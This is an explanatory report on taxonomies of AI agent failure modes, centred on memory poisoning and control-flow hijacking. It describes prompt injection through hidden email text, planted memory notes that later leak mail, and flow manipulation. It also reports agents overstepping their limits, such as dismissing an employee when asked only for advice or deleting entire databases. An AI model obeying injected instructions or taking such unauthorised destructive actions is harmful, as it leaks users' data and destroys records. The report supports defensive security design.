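# Taxonomies of AI agent failure modes and their use in secure development: memory hardening and control-flow isolation

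## What is an AI agent, and what counts as a failure mode?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions outside the model that send an email, query a database or run a program. Many agents also have a memory that outlasts the session. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can leak a mailbox or delete a file by mistake, and outsiders can cause some of these errors on purpose. Security teams have therefore drawn up taxonomies of agent failure modes, which are organised lists of the distinct ways an agent can go wrong, by accident or through an attacker. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presented one such list to help security professionals and machine learning engineers at the design stage.

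Two categories on these lists have corresponding design principles. Memory poisoning means getting harmful content stored in an agent's lasting memory so that it affects later behaviour. Memory hardening addresses this with controls on what may enter memory, who may read it, how far the system trusts it and how it is repaired. Control-flow hijacking means changing which tools an agent calls or the order in which it calls them. Control-flow isolation is meant to prevent this by stopping untrusted content from adding to or changing the planned tool calls.

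### The agent loop

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, is the source of Microsoft's list of failure modes. It starts from a World Economic Forum definition of agents as "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals". The systems it includes under this definition range from a single agent that follows set steps when a user asks to groups of agents that respond to events and choose their own steps. Most of these systems have some or all of five abilities: autonomy, observing an environment, acting on it, memory, and collaboration with other agents.

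An email assistant has the first four. Suppose a user asks it to deal with the morning's mail.

1. **Read.** The software around the model assembles a text from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each tool and perhaps some notes from earlier sessions.
2. **Plan.** The model works out a next step, here to fetch the unread messages.
3. **Call a tool.** The model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries it out.
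4. **Read the result.** The software adds the fetched messages to the running text, and the model processes the longer text. If the job needs another step, the loop goes back to planning.
5. **Remember.** The assistant may save a note for future sessions, for instance that invoices go to the accounts department.

The model receives all its input as one running text. This is convenient, but it also creates a problem. Anyone can send an email, so when the assistant reads its search results, a stranger's words can enter the same text as the user's request.

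### Why instructions and data run together

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) write that instructions should be executed and data should be processed. For the email assistant, the user's request is an instruction and the messages are data, whatever they contain.

Older software can enforce the separation between commands and data. In an SQL injection attack, a website's database runs text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database engine to treat the text as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that operation marks which text is a command and which is data.

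The same gap exists in the model's first layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In a standard model, a word gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the word's role from context. Developers can help by putting markers around untrusted text or by training the model to rank its sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training models to prioritize the most trusted instructions. Markers and role labels are useful, but they do not create a hard security boundary, according to the survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

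Attackers exploit the gap through **indirect prompt injection**, in which they hide instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Microsoft calls this cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. In direct prompt injection, the user types the instructions. In an example from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, an email contains hidden text asking for internal mail to be sent to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the message and, if the attack works, forwards the mail as though the user had requested it. The attacker needs no access to the mailbox and can send the same message to many people, but the agent must be able to both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

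Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, tested how well models distinguish the two. They placed an unrelated instruction, called a probe, once among the instructions and once inside the data, and compared the outputs. A model with good separation carries out the probe when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. None of the models they tested did so reliably.

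*ASIDE* (Zverev and colleagues) applied a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that the same word looks different to the model as data than as an instruction, and trained the models on ordinary instruction-following examples. Separation scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over standard versions of the same models. The average attack success rate (the share of test attacks that reach their goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of injections in text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Clearer labelling inside the model therefore helps, but many attacks still succeed, at least in the fairly small models tested.

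Larger commercial models resist indirect prompt injection better, but none of those tested in a large public competition resisted every attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a fake marketing email led an inbox assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to show no sign of the attack. The participants had seen the conversation and knew which tool call to target. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn.

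Newer attack success rates depend heavily on who is attacking, and they mean little unless one also knows the number of tries and the exact configuration. On a benchmark that grew out of such competitions, Anthropic reports a 1.0% chance that an attacker with 15 tries succeeds against Fable 5.1. A stronger automated attacker, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used for the test, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts. Detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced this to 12.80%. Without the detectors, every successful attack in that test went through an older model to which the system hands some requests.

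Could training ever close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it cannot, as long as both kinds of text pass through the same internal representations. Part of their argument is a guessing game. Take one representation from inside the model and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

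$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. If they coincide, TV is 0 and the guess is a coin flip. Only if they never overlap is TV equal to 1 and the error zero. For single-token embeddings some overlap is certain, since a word like "the" turns up in both kinds of text. For the deeper layers, which take in context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap. That is a real weak point, because context is exactly what a trained model uses to tell the roles apart. They add a separate argument that no finite amount of training can certify the same behaviour across the endless ways of encoding one piece of content.

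Even if fully accepted, the result rules out a guarantee but not a very low failure rate. It also does not apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead. David C gives much the same practical advice without the mathematics. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them. Since nobody can fully eliminate this confusion, he argues, designers should use ordinary deterministic code to limit what the model can do.

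### Two kinds of memory, two kinds of flow

An agent's short-term memory is its context, the running text of the current session. If the user tells the assistant to reply only to colleagues, that instruction stays in the context and shapes each later step. The instruction is lost when the session ends.

Long-term memory is a store outside the model. The software searches it and copies relevant entries into the context of a new session. A note that the user dislikes meetings before ten can reappear a month later, even if everyone has forgotten it. Bryan and colleagues built an email assistant for a poisoning test. It had tools to read and write such a store and could decide for itself what to save.

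Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) has separate entries for session context contamination and memory poisoning, which differ in how long a bad input stays active. In session context contamination, an attacker introduces data early in a session that biases the agent's reasoning later in that session. In memory poisoning, a single successful injection can carry over into later sessions.

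The other distinction, between control flow and data flow, concerns what an attacker changes. Control flow is the selection and sequence of tool calls, a definition that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts from systems security. A plan can also contain branches, where a call happens only if an earlier result meets some condition. Data flow is how content from one step becomes an input to another. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the latest invoice from a supplier and forward it to accounts. The control flow is "search, then forward", and the data flow is the invoice's path from the search to the forwarding step.

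A hidden instruction that makes the assistant delete a folder as well changes the control flow. If the supplier's message instead contains a false bank account number, the assistant makes exactly the two calls the user wanted, but the accounts department still pays the wrong person. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "data-flow attacks" for attacks like this, where the plan stays valid but the content moving through it causes the harm.

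### What a failure mode is

The term "failure mode" comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering practice that the US military wrote into a procedure in 1949 and that aerospace firms and car makers later adopted. Engineers break a system into parts and list the ways each part can fail, the effect of each failure, and the control that would prevent or catch it. For example, a valve can stick open and flood a tank, or stick closed and starve a pump. These are two failure modes of the same part, and they may need different controls. Many versions of FMEA also score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

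Bryan and colleagues describe their own work on agents as an analysis of this type. Applied to the email assistant, a few lines of a worksheet might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mail | The model follows an instruction in a stranger's message | Private mail leaves the company | Code outside the model blocks unknown recipients |
| Long-term memory | The assistant saves a false or harmful note | Later sessions act on the note | The user confirms new notes and can delete old ones |
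| Sending mail | The assistant picks the wrong person from the address book | A colleague reads a confidential file | The user approves the recipient |
| Tidying the mailbox | The assistant deletes old mail to make room for new | Records disappear | The tool moves mail to a recoverable folder |

The failures in the last two rows can happen without an attacker. The mailbox example follows a scenario in the Microsoft document, in which an agent that adds entries to a database finds the storage nearly full and deletes all the existing entries.

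People often use "failure mode" interchangeably with three related terms. A **vulnerability** is a weakness that makes a failure possible, such as the assistant saving notes without any check. An **attack technique** is a way to exploit that weakness, such as hiding an instruction in an email. The **failure mode** is what then goes wrong in the system. In this example, a harmful note enters lasting memory and shapes later behaviour. The **effect** is the resulting damage, such as a stranger receiving confidential mail.

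Separating these terms matters because each points to a different control. A filter that recognises one attack technique does not stop a different one. Requiring the user to approve every new note addresses the failure mode itself, whether the cause is a known technique, a future one or a mistake by the model, provided the user reads the notes.

Published lists mix these categories. Bryan and colleagues list eight effects separately from their failure modes, but "knowledge loss" is an effect and "organizational knowledge loss" is a failure mode. They call agent impersonation a vulnerability, and another of their entries, "insufficient isolation", names a weakness. The 2026 additions include a "visual attack", which is a technique. A developer can work around this by asking the same questions about every entry. Microsoft recommends asking whether the failure can occur in one's own system,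 under what conditions, and whether a control exists that would detect or prevent it. Answering these questions is close to filling in a row of the worksheet.

### Trust boundaries and the secure development lifecycle

Security engineers decide where a control belongs by diagramming the system and marking its trust boundaries. A trust boundary is where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one and must be checked. The email assistant has one between incoming mail and the model's context, another between the context and long-term memory, and a third between the model's requests and the tools that carry them out. Because the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data once mail has entered its context, much of the protection has to come from checks at the memory and the tools.

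A secure development lifecycle builds security work into design, coding, testing and release. Microsoft made its own version mandatory for its products in 2004. During design, a team typically goes through a diagram of the system and asks what could go wrong at each boundary, and a taxonomy of failure modes gives it a list to start from. Bryan and colleagues want developers to consult their taxonomy at this stage because that is when developers settle the trust boundaries and the architecture. Microsoft also warns that checks on outside components and on the identity of other agents cost substantially more to add after deployment, though it gives no figures.

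## How are taxonomies of agent failure modes built?

A team that begins its design review with a published list depends on its compilers having used the right sources. Some compilers ask experts what could go wrong. Others sort the attacks described in research papers or read logs of failed agent runs. Microsoft's taxonomy comes mainly from experts, backed by the company's own testing. It is a good main example because Microsoft has already revised it once.

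### How Microsoft compiled the 2025 version

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do, compiled the taxonomy. The team had earlier lists to build on. In 2019 Microsoft published failure modes for older kinds of machine learning. In 2020 it worked with MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and 11 other organisations on the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of security failures in AI systems. That catalogue has since grown into MITRE ATLAS, which security teams use to look up known attack methods.

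Microsoft says it built its agent taxonomy in three steps. Its red team first catalogued failures it had found while testing the company's own agents. Colleagues in research, security response, responsible AI and several agent-building groups then vetted and refined the list. Finally, the team interviewed outside practitioners who develop agents and agent frameworks, and refined the taxonomy further based on their input.

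In the white paper's account, Bryan and colleagues instead began with interviews, to find out what kinds of agents exist and what kinds are coming. They then looked for failures by attacking running systems, reviewing code and threat models, reading existing research, and talking to people working on future designs. The order matters a little, because interviews held at the end can only correct a list whose scope is already set. Neither account gives the number of systems tested or people interviewed, or reports whether two people sorting the same failures would have put them in the same categories.

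Expert judgement is useful in a young field because experts can list a failure before anyone has suffered it. But readers can't tell which entries came from a test and which from foresight. The entries in Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy have no field for evidence, and when Microsoft announced the revision a year later, it described the 2025 version as "largely forward-looking".

### The axes, the categories and an entry

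Bryan and colleagues sort failures along two axes. A security failure damages the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. The other axis separates failures that are "novel", meaning unique to agents, from "existing" ones that also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. This gives 27 categories:

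| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Agent compromise; agent injection (adding a malicious agent); agent impersonation; agent flow manipulation; agent provisioning poisoning (tampering with how new agents are set up); multi-agent jailbreaks | Intra-agent responsible AI issues (harmful content passing between agents); harms of allocation (unequal service to users); organizational knowledge loss; prioritization leading to user safety issues |
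| Existing | Memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; XPIA; human-in-the-loop bypass (getting round human approval); function compromise; incorrect permissions; resource exhaustion; insufficient isolation; excessive agency; loss of data provenance | Hallucinations; bias amplification; misinterpretation of instructions; user impersonation (an agent passing as a person); parasocial relationships (unhealthy attachment to an agent); insufficient transparency and accountability; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent (approval requests that leave out what the user needs to know) |

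The security and safety columns do not divide failures into attacks and accidents. Excessive agency is in the security column, but its sample scenario has no attacker. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. In the safety column, a user tells an agent to get rid of a record and the agent deletes the whole table, a loss of data that most security engineers would call an integrity or availability problem. A team that gives the two columns to separate departments could easily leave some failures with nobody in charge of them.

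The entry closest to control-flow hijacking is agent flow manipulation. In paraphrase, it reads:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Description | An attacker compromises part of the system to end, redirect or otherwise change the agents' flow. The attack can come through a crafted prompt, the agent framework or the network. |
| Potential impact | The system bypasses a security control, or its result changes because actions were skipped, added or reordered. |
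| Potential effects | Agent misalignment, agent action abuse, user harm, loss of user trust, incorrect decisions, denial of service |
| Where it is likely | Multi-agent systems whose flow changes as they run, or whose agents are distributed across systems |
| Sample scenario | A crafted prompt makes one agent end its output with a word that the framework treats as a stop signal. The process ends early and the output changes. |

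The scenario and the "where it is likely" field give a developer something to check. The effects field is less useful. All six novel security entries list the same six effects, so it can't help a developer decide which entry to address first.

Entries for existing failures are shorter, with only a description, a reason why agents raise the risk and a scenario. The entries for memory poisoning and XPIA therefore don't list effects or affected systems. This gap is odd because Bryan and colleagues call XPIA "potentially the most significant failure mode for agentic AI systems". Some names also differ between the overview and the entries. For example, the overview lists "memory poisoning and theft", but the entry is called "memory poisoning" and doesn't cover theft.

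### What changed in 2026

Microsoft gives four reasons for the June 2026 revision. First, open-source agent frameworks spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, gathered over 336,000 stars on GitHub, and an audit shortly after launch found 512 vulnerabilities. Second, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, became common, and public records listed 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. Third, computer-use agents, which operate graphical interfaces, moved from research into production. Fourth, the red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents.

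The revision adds seven categories:

- Agentic supply chain compromise: an outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without taking over the whole agent.
- Inter-agent trust escalation: a compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and the coordinating agent doesn't check.
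- Computer-use agent visual attack: content on a screen looks harmless to people but contains instructions for the agent.
- Session context contamination: the counterpart of memory poisoning within a single session.
- MCP and plugin abuse: a tool server or tool description exploits the trust built into the connection protocol.
- Capability or architecture disclosure: the agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval logic, which helps an attacker plan.

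Some of these additions exist because the technology is new, while others subdivide topics the first version already covered. Microsoft says the old entry on agent compromise didn't sufficiently distinguish taking over an agent from redirecting its goal, and that the old entry on compromised functions predated the common protocols. The additions also overlap. For example, a malicious tool description from a public registry fits both supply chain compromise and MCP abuse.

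Microsoft's announcement describes new categories but doesn't mention any that were merged or dropped. If all 27 earlier categories remain, there are now 34. Microsoft writes that a year of testing "confirmed some predictions, falsified others", but doesn't identify the predictions that failed. Knowing which ones failed would have helped anyone who had built controls around the 2025 version.

### OWASP's list by consensus

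OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its top-ten list of web application risks. It released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. OWASP (2025) reports more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. An expert board then evaluated the draft. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders, adds that there was a large public consultation, and defines the ten entries roughly as follows:

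1. Agent goal hijack: an attacker uses text the agent reads to change its goals.
2. Tool misuse and exploitation: the agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: the agent inherits or passes on more access than its task needs.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: tools, prompts, models or agents loaded from outside bring in malicious behaviour.
5. Unexpected code execution: crafted input leads the agent to write or run unsafe code.
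6. Memory and context poisoning: an attacker plants false or harmful content in the agent's memory, document store or current context.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: an attacker can forge, alter or replay messages between agents.
8. Cascading failures: a single fault spreads through connected agents.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: people approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's output too much.
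10. Rogue agents: a compromised or malicious agent departs from its intended purpose.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) presents its list as a response to real incidents. It names a case for six of the ten entries. In one of these cases, EchoLeak, hidden text in an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data. It describes the other four entries (privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and misplaced human trust) without naming a case. Those four may be just as real, but there is less published evidence for them.

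The entries overlap, which is unsurprising in a list meant to focus attention. Hijacked workflows appear in the presentation's definitions of goal hijack, tool misuse and rogue agents. The example for misplaced human trust starts with a poisoned memory entry, which belongs under the sixth category. A team counting its incidents by OWASP category would need its own rule for these cases, or two people could produce different totals from the same reports.

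OWASP and Microsoft did not arrive at their similar categories independently. The OWASP review board included Peter Bryan and Dan Jones of Microsoft's red team, and Microsoft's 2025 white paper lists an earlier OWASP document on agent threats among its related work. These links make it easier to translate between the two vocabularies, but they also make agreement between the lists weak evidence that either is complete.

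### Sorting the published attacks

Building a taxonomy from a literature review makes it easier to trace an entry to its evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) screened 186 candidate sources dated up to July 2026 and kept 98, including papers, security advisories and incident reports. It excluded ordinary model errors and hallucinations, so its taxonomy covers only attacks.

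Before sorting, they had to decide what counts as one attack. They separated two attacks if the causal mechanism or the attack surface differed materially, or if differences in access, delivery, insertion point, activation or an essential target made for a different process. Different wording, a different victim model or different damage was not enough. This produced 284 attacks. Each went into exactly one of eight classes according to its decisive mechanism:

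| Class | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Tool, MCP and action-layer attacks | 70 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 57 |
| Agent skills and supply-chain attacks | 51 |
| Memory and RAG poisoning | 34 |
| Computer-use and coding-agent attacks | 24 |
| Backdoors and trigger-conditioned compromise | 19 |
| Multi-agent attacks | 18 |
| Goal, task and planning manipulation | 11 |

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means fetching passages from a document store and adding them to the model's context. An attack belongs in the memory class only if it requires poisoning the stored material. If a document merely carries an instruction to the agent, the attack counts as prompt injection. This rule classifies many attacks that the Microsoft and OWASP lists leave ambiguous.

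How far can other people apply the rules and get the same answer? The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Truong-Le and colleagues report 78.62% agreement on the attack class and a kappa of 0.75, which is respectable for eight categories.

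However, that figure only covers attacks that both coders recorded independently and that had complete labels. One coder listed 280 attacks and the other 251, which made 367 distinct records. They shared 164 of these, and 159 had complete labels. The coders agreed on 78.62% of the 159, or 125 attacks, so they independently recorded and classified the same attack in about a third of the 367 cases. Some of the mismatch probably comes from splitting one attack into two or merging two into one. The coders agreed much more on how to classify attacks than on which ones to count, and the total of 284 depends heavily on a later review that settled their differences.

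The class sizes also reflect what researchers chose to study, and Truong-Le and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of real-world prevalence or severity. Some of the patterns they found follow from the class definitions. For example, all 18 multi-agent attacks spread from agent to agent, but the class included only attacks that depended on interaction between agents.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, avoid the forced choice. They reviewed 66 studies and described each threat on four dimensions:

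$$\mathcal{T} = \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{B}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{A} \rangle$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the part of the system the threat affects, such as memory or planning. $\mathcal{B}$ is the trust boundary through which the threat enters or spreads. $\mathcal{P}$ is the security property it violates, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the kind of agent system in which researchers have tested it. A threat can have several labels in each dimension. For example, poisoning a memory that several agents share affects memory and knowledge, crosses the boundary between agents, and violates the integrity of stored knowledge.

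These labels are quite practical for a design review because the boundary label suggests where a check could go and the property label suggests what it should protect. However, the labels don't record the order of events, so two attacks can have the same labels even if one poisons the memory before misusing a tool and the other does the reverse. Overlapping labels also make it harder to count the threats of each kind.

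Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar choice in *Clawed and Dangerous*. They reviewed 50 papers and made failure mode one of six dimensions, with nine classes they describe as "not mutually exclusive". In their example, a compromised plugin enables an indirect prompt injection, which gives the agent access it should not have, so one incident falls into three classes.

### Reading the logs of failed runs

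Taxonomies built by experts or from literature reviews mostly start from what an attacker might do. Others start from runs in which an agent failed at an ordinary task. The best-known of these is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). Six expert annotators read runs from seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. They repeatedly checked their agreement and refined the definitions, reaching a kappa of 0.88. MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups: system design issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Typical modes are disobeying the task specification, repeating a step and ignoring another agent's input.

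Reading logs takes a long time, so Cemri and colleagues also built a language-model annotator. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which uses MAST to compare failed runs, reports that the annotator reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 against the experts in the original validation.

Later users agreed less. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software-engineering backgrounds used four broad categories derived from MAST. They could assign several categories to a run but had to pick one as primary. Their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two coders, was 0.62 for the primary category and 0.81 for the type of step at which the failure occurred. So it seems easier to find where a run went wrong than to say which of several problems was the main one. The 0.88 for MAST came from people who were revising the definitions as they went, and agreement will probably be lower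 for a team that uses the finished list.

MAST also fits some systems better than others. It was developed from systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different owners and keep their information private. Some of their failures, such as never discovering a capability that another agent has, have no MAST counterpart. Three MAST modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise in that setting. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a smaller misfit in a forecasting system, where agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates and no single MAST entry described this cleanly.

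*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) assigns only one label to each failed run. The label applies to the critical step, defined as the first failure from which the agent does not recover. In one run, an assistant misread a product listing and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. Annotators first marked every failure in a run and then chose the critical one. To build the categories, they wrote short descriptions of the failures, merged similar ones, and stopped when new runs no longer produced new kinds of failure.

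This produced nine categories:

- failure to follow instructions or the plan
- invention of new information
- invalid tool calls
- misinterpretation of tool output
- a plan that doesn't match the user's intent
- under-specified user intent
- a request that no available tool can carry out
- guardrails that block the run
- system failure

A checklist of yes/no questions distinguishes similar categories. For example, the label is a failure to follow the plan if the agent departed from a correct plan, and a mismatch with the user's intent if the plan was wrong from the start. Three annotators labelled each of 30 runs, with a mean pairwise kappa of 0.89. The categories are mutually exclusive partly by definition, because a run may contain many failures but only the critical one counts.

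Annotators labelled 45 of the 170 runs after the categories were final. These 45 came from other researchers' datasets, and Barke and colleagues treat them as a check that the taxonomy carries over to new systems. This check is fairly weak, because annotators couldn't add a tenth category when a failure fit the existing nine badly. The results do show how much the mix of failures depends on the system. Under-specified user intent accounted for a third of critical failures on a set of retail tasks but for none in a general-purpose system that browses the web and handles files, where blocked access accounted for about a fifth.

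Agreement between annotators also depends on the kind of failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) built its taxonomy from agents doing research tasks, and found that annotators can settle a case more easily when the failure leaves a concrete trace, such as code that contradicts the report. It treats its findings on cognitive depth and adaptability as less certain, because identifying those failures requires judging the agent's thinking.

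### One incident under several names

Suppose the email assistant reads a hidden instruction in a stranger's message and saves it as a note. A week later, the note causes the assistant to send a copy of an unrelated reply to an outside address. The message is the route, the saved note is the failure in memory, the extra sending step is a change in control flow, and the leaked reply is the effect.

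Under Microsoft's taxonomy, this incident counts as XPIA, memory poisoning and arguably agent flow manipulation. Truong-Le and colleagues would put it in the memory class alone, since the attack depends on the stored note. MAST has no entry for any of its causes. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, matched several kinds of failure to MAST and put prompt injection, memory poisoning and hallucination under "task derailment". A developer can learn from that label that the agent left its task, but not whether to fix the mail reader, the memory or the model.

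This case is hard to label with AgentRx for a different reason. In AgentRx, the label goes to the first unrecoverable step of a run, but here the note went into memory in an earlier session. Someone who reads only the second session's log would see the agent take an unplanned action and would probably label it a failure to follow the plan.

The table gives the nearest names in each list. Control-flow hijacking rarely has an entry of its own.

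| List | Memory poisoning | Control-flow hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues, 2025 | Memory poisoning; targeted knowledge base poisoning for document stores | Agent flow manipulation |
| Microsoft, 2026 additions | Session context contamination, for effects within one session | Goal hijacking |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues (OWASP) | Memory and context poisoning | Agent goal hijack; tool misuse and exploitation |
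| Truong-Le and colleagues | Memory and RAG poisoning | Prompt injection and action hijacking; goal, task and planning manipulation |
| Baek and colleagues | Knowledge and memory poisoning; shared-memory contamination | Goal hijacking; unauthorized action |
| Chen and colleagues | Memory poisoning | Tool misuse |
| Cemri and colleagues (MAST) | No entry; may appear as task derailment | No entry; may appear as task derailment |
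| Barke and colleagues (AgentRx) | No entry | No entry; may appear as failure to follow the plan |

Most names for memory poisoning contain the word "memory," but the entries differ in scope. OWASP's entry covers the current context, which Microsoft now treats separately, and document stores, which had their own entry in the 2025 taxonomy.

The names in the last column differ more in meaning. Goal hijacking and control-flow hijacking often happen together, but either can occur alone. An assistant can keep the user's goal and make one extra tool call for the attacker, and an agent whose goal has changed may still call the same tools in the same order. OWASP's press release called the first entry "agent behavior hijacking", while the published list calls it "agent goal hijack". The difference matters in testing because testers can log an agent's behaviour with a tool but have to infer its goal.

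### Has "novel" held up?

Bryan and colleagues used "novel" for failures that had not appeared in AI systems without agents. The label mostly fits that definition, since agent impersonation, for example, requires agents, but in practice it separates multi-agent systems from all others. They describe all six novel security failures as likely in multi-agent systems. They classify tool compromise and human-in-the-loop bypass as existing failures, although a plain chatbot has no tools to compromise and no actions to approve.

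However, only 18 of the 284 published attacks in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues are in the multi-agent class, while 91 are in the prompt injection and memory poisoning classes, both of which Microsoft calls "existing". Baek and colleagues likewise found that the empirical studies they selected mostly dealt with single agents. The failures that Microsoft's own testers exploited or observed most often in the following year, according to the company, were also existing types. Researchers and testers can only attack the systems they have, so the low multi-agent numbers may change as more companies connect their agents to one another.

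The 2026 revision uses the word "novel" more loosely. Microsoft calls agentic supply chain compromise novel because agents now take natural-language tool definitions from outside registries. But the 2025 taxonomy listed compromised tools as an "existing" failure mode, and that entry included tools that feed new instructions to the agent. Whether such an attack is novel depends on how narrowly the category is defined. For a team building a single email assistant, the most relevant entries are in the row marked "existing".

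## What is memory poisoning, and how often does it work?

Memory poisoning is one of those "existing" failures. In Bryan and colleagues' example, a planted note makes an assistant send the attacker a copy of anything the user asks it to email.

A memory poisoning attack works only if the agent saves the attacker's content and a later session retrieves it and acts on it. Some researchers count an attack as successful once the content is in memory, while others count only its effects on later sessions, so studies of similar attacks can report very different success rates.

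### What sets it apart from similar failures

In ordinary indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text must be in the model's context each time it takes effect, so if the text arrived in an email, deleting the email ends the attack. Memory poisoning needs only one successful write to the agent's memory, and the attack can then continue without the email. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, compare this to the difference between reflected and stored cross-site scripting, a web attack in which a page runs an outsider's code. A reflected script runs only for someone who opens a doctored link, while a stored script stays on the site and runs for every visitor.

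The delay between planting a memory and its taking effect makes attacks harder to investigate. Microsoft's account of how it protects Copilot's memory notes that a planted memory can take effect when the original context is gone and the user is less alert. Prompt injection is still a common way to plant these memories. Microsoft's red team frequently saw both memory poisoning and prompt injection in the year before the 2026 revision of its taxonomy, often in the same attack.

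Poisoning a document store differs from memory poisoning mainly in who writes the entry. In Microsoft's example, an agent that helps with performance reviews reads a store of feedback from colleagues. Loose permissions let an employee add praise for themselves, and the agent gives them a better review. Ordinary access controls would fix that, but they don't fix memory poisoning, because the agent has permission to write to its own memory and an outsider only has to influence what it writes.

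Session context contamination is closer to memory poisoning, but it ends with the session. Microsoft's testers found it highly effective and hard to detect, because no single step looks clearly abnormal. Detecting it requires analysing behaviour across the whole session, which most of the systems they attacked couldn't do. Contamination becomes memory poisoning if the software saves a summary of the session.

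A memory can also become harmful without containing anything false. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, tested six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna. In some tests, they gave the agent only authentic records of successful tasks and changed which records it kept, or the order in which it merged them into memory. This made agents choose wrongly on questions they had answered correctly with unaltered memory. The researchers set up these conditions themselves, so it's unclear how easily an outsider could do the same. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem in a defence that learns from attacks. After a real attack, the defence writes a faulty rule that blocks the original attack but causes a lasting loss of availability.

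### Early attacks needed more access

AgentPoison, from 2024, required the attacker to put malicious examples directly into an agent's memory or document store, where a trigger in a later request would retrieve them. An attacker with that much access could probably do worse things. According to Pan and colleagues, MINJA, from 2025, planted memories through ordinary user queries and feedback, without modifying stored records directly. The attacker still had to be able to talk to the agent as a user.

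Most of the tests below assume an attacker with less access, who can only put content where the agent will read it. Anyone who knows an email assistant's address can do this.

### Microsoft's email assistant

Bryan and colleagues ran their test on an assistant built with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had semantic memory for facts, episodic memory for past events and procedural memory for ways of doing things. The assistant chose whether to reply to each incoming email, ignore it or notify the user.

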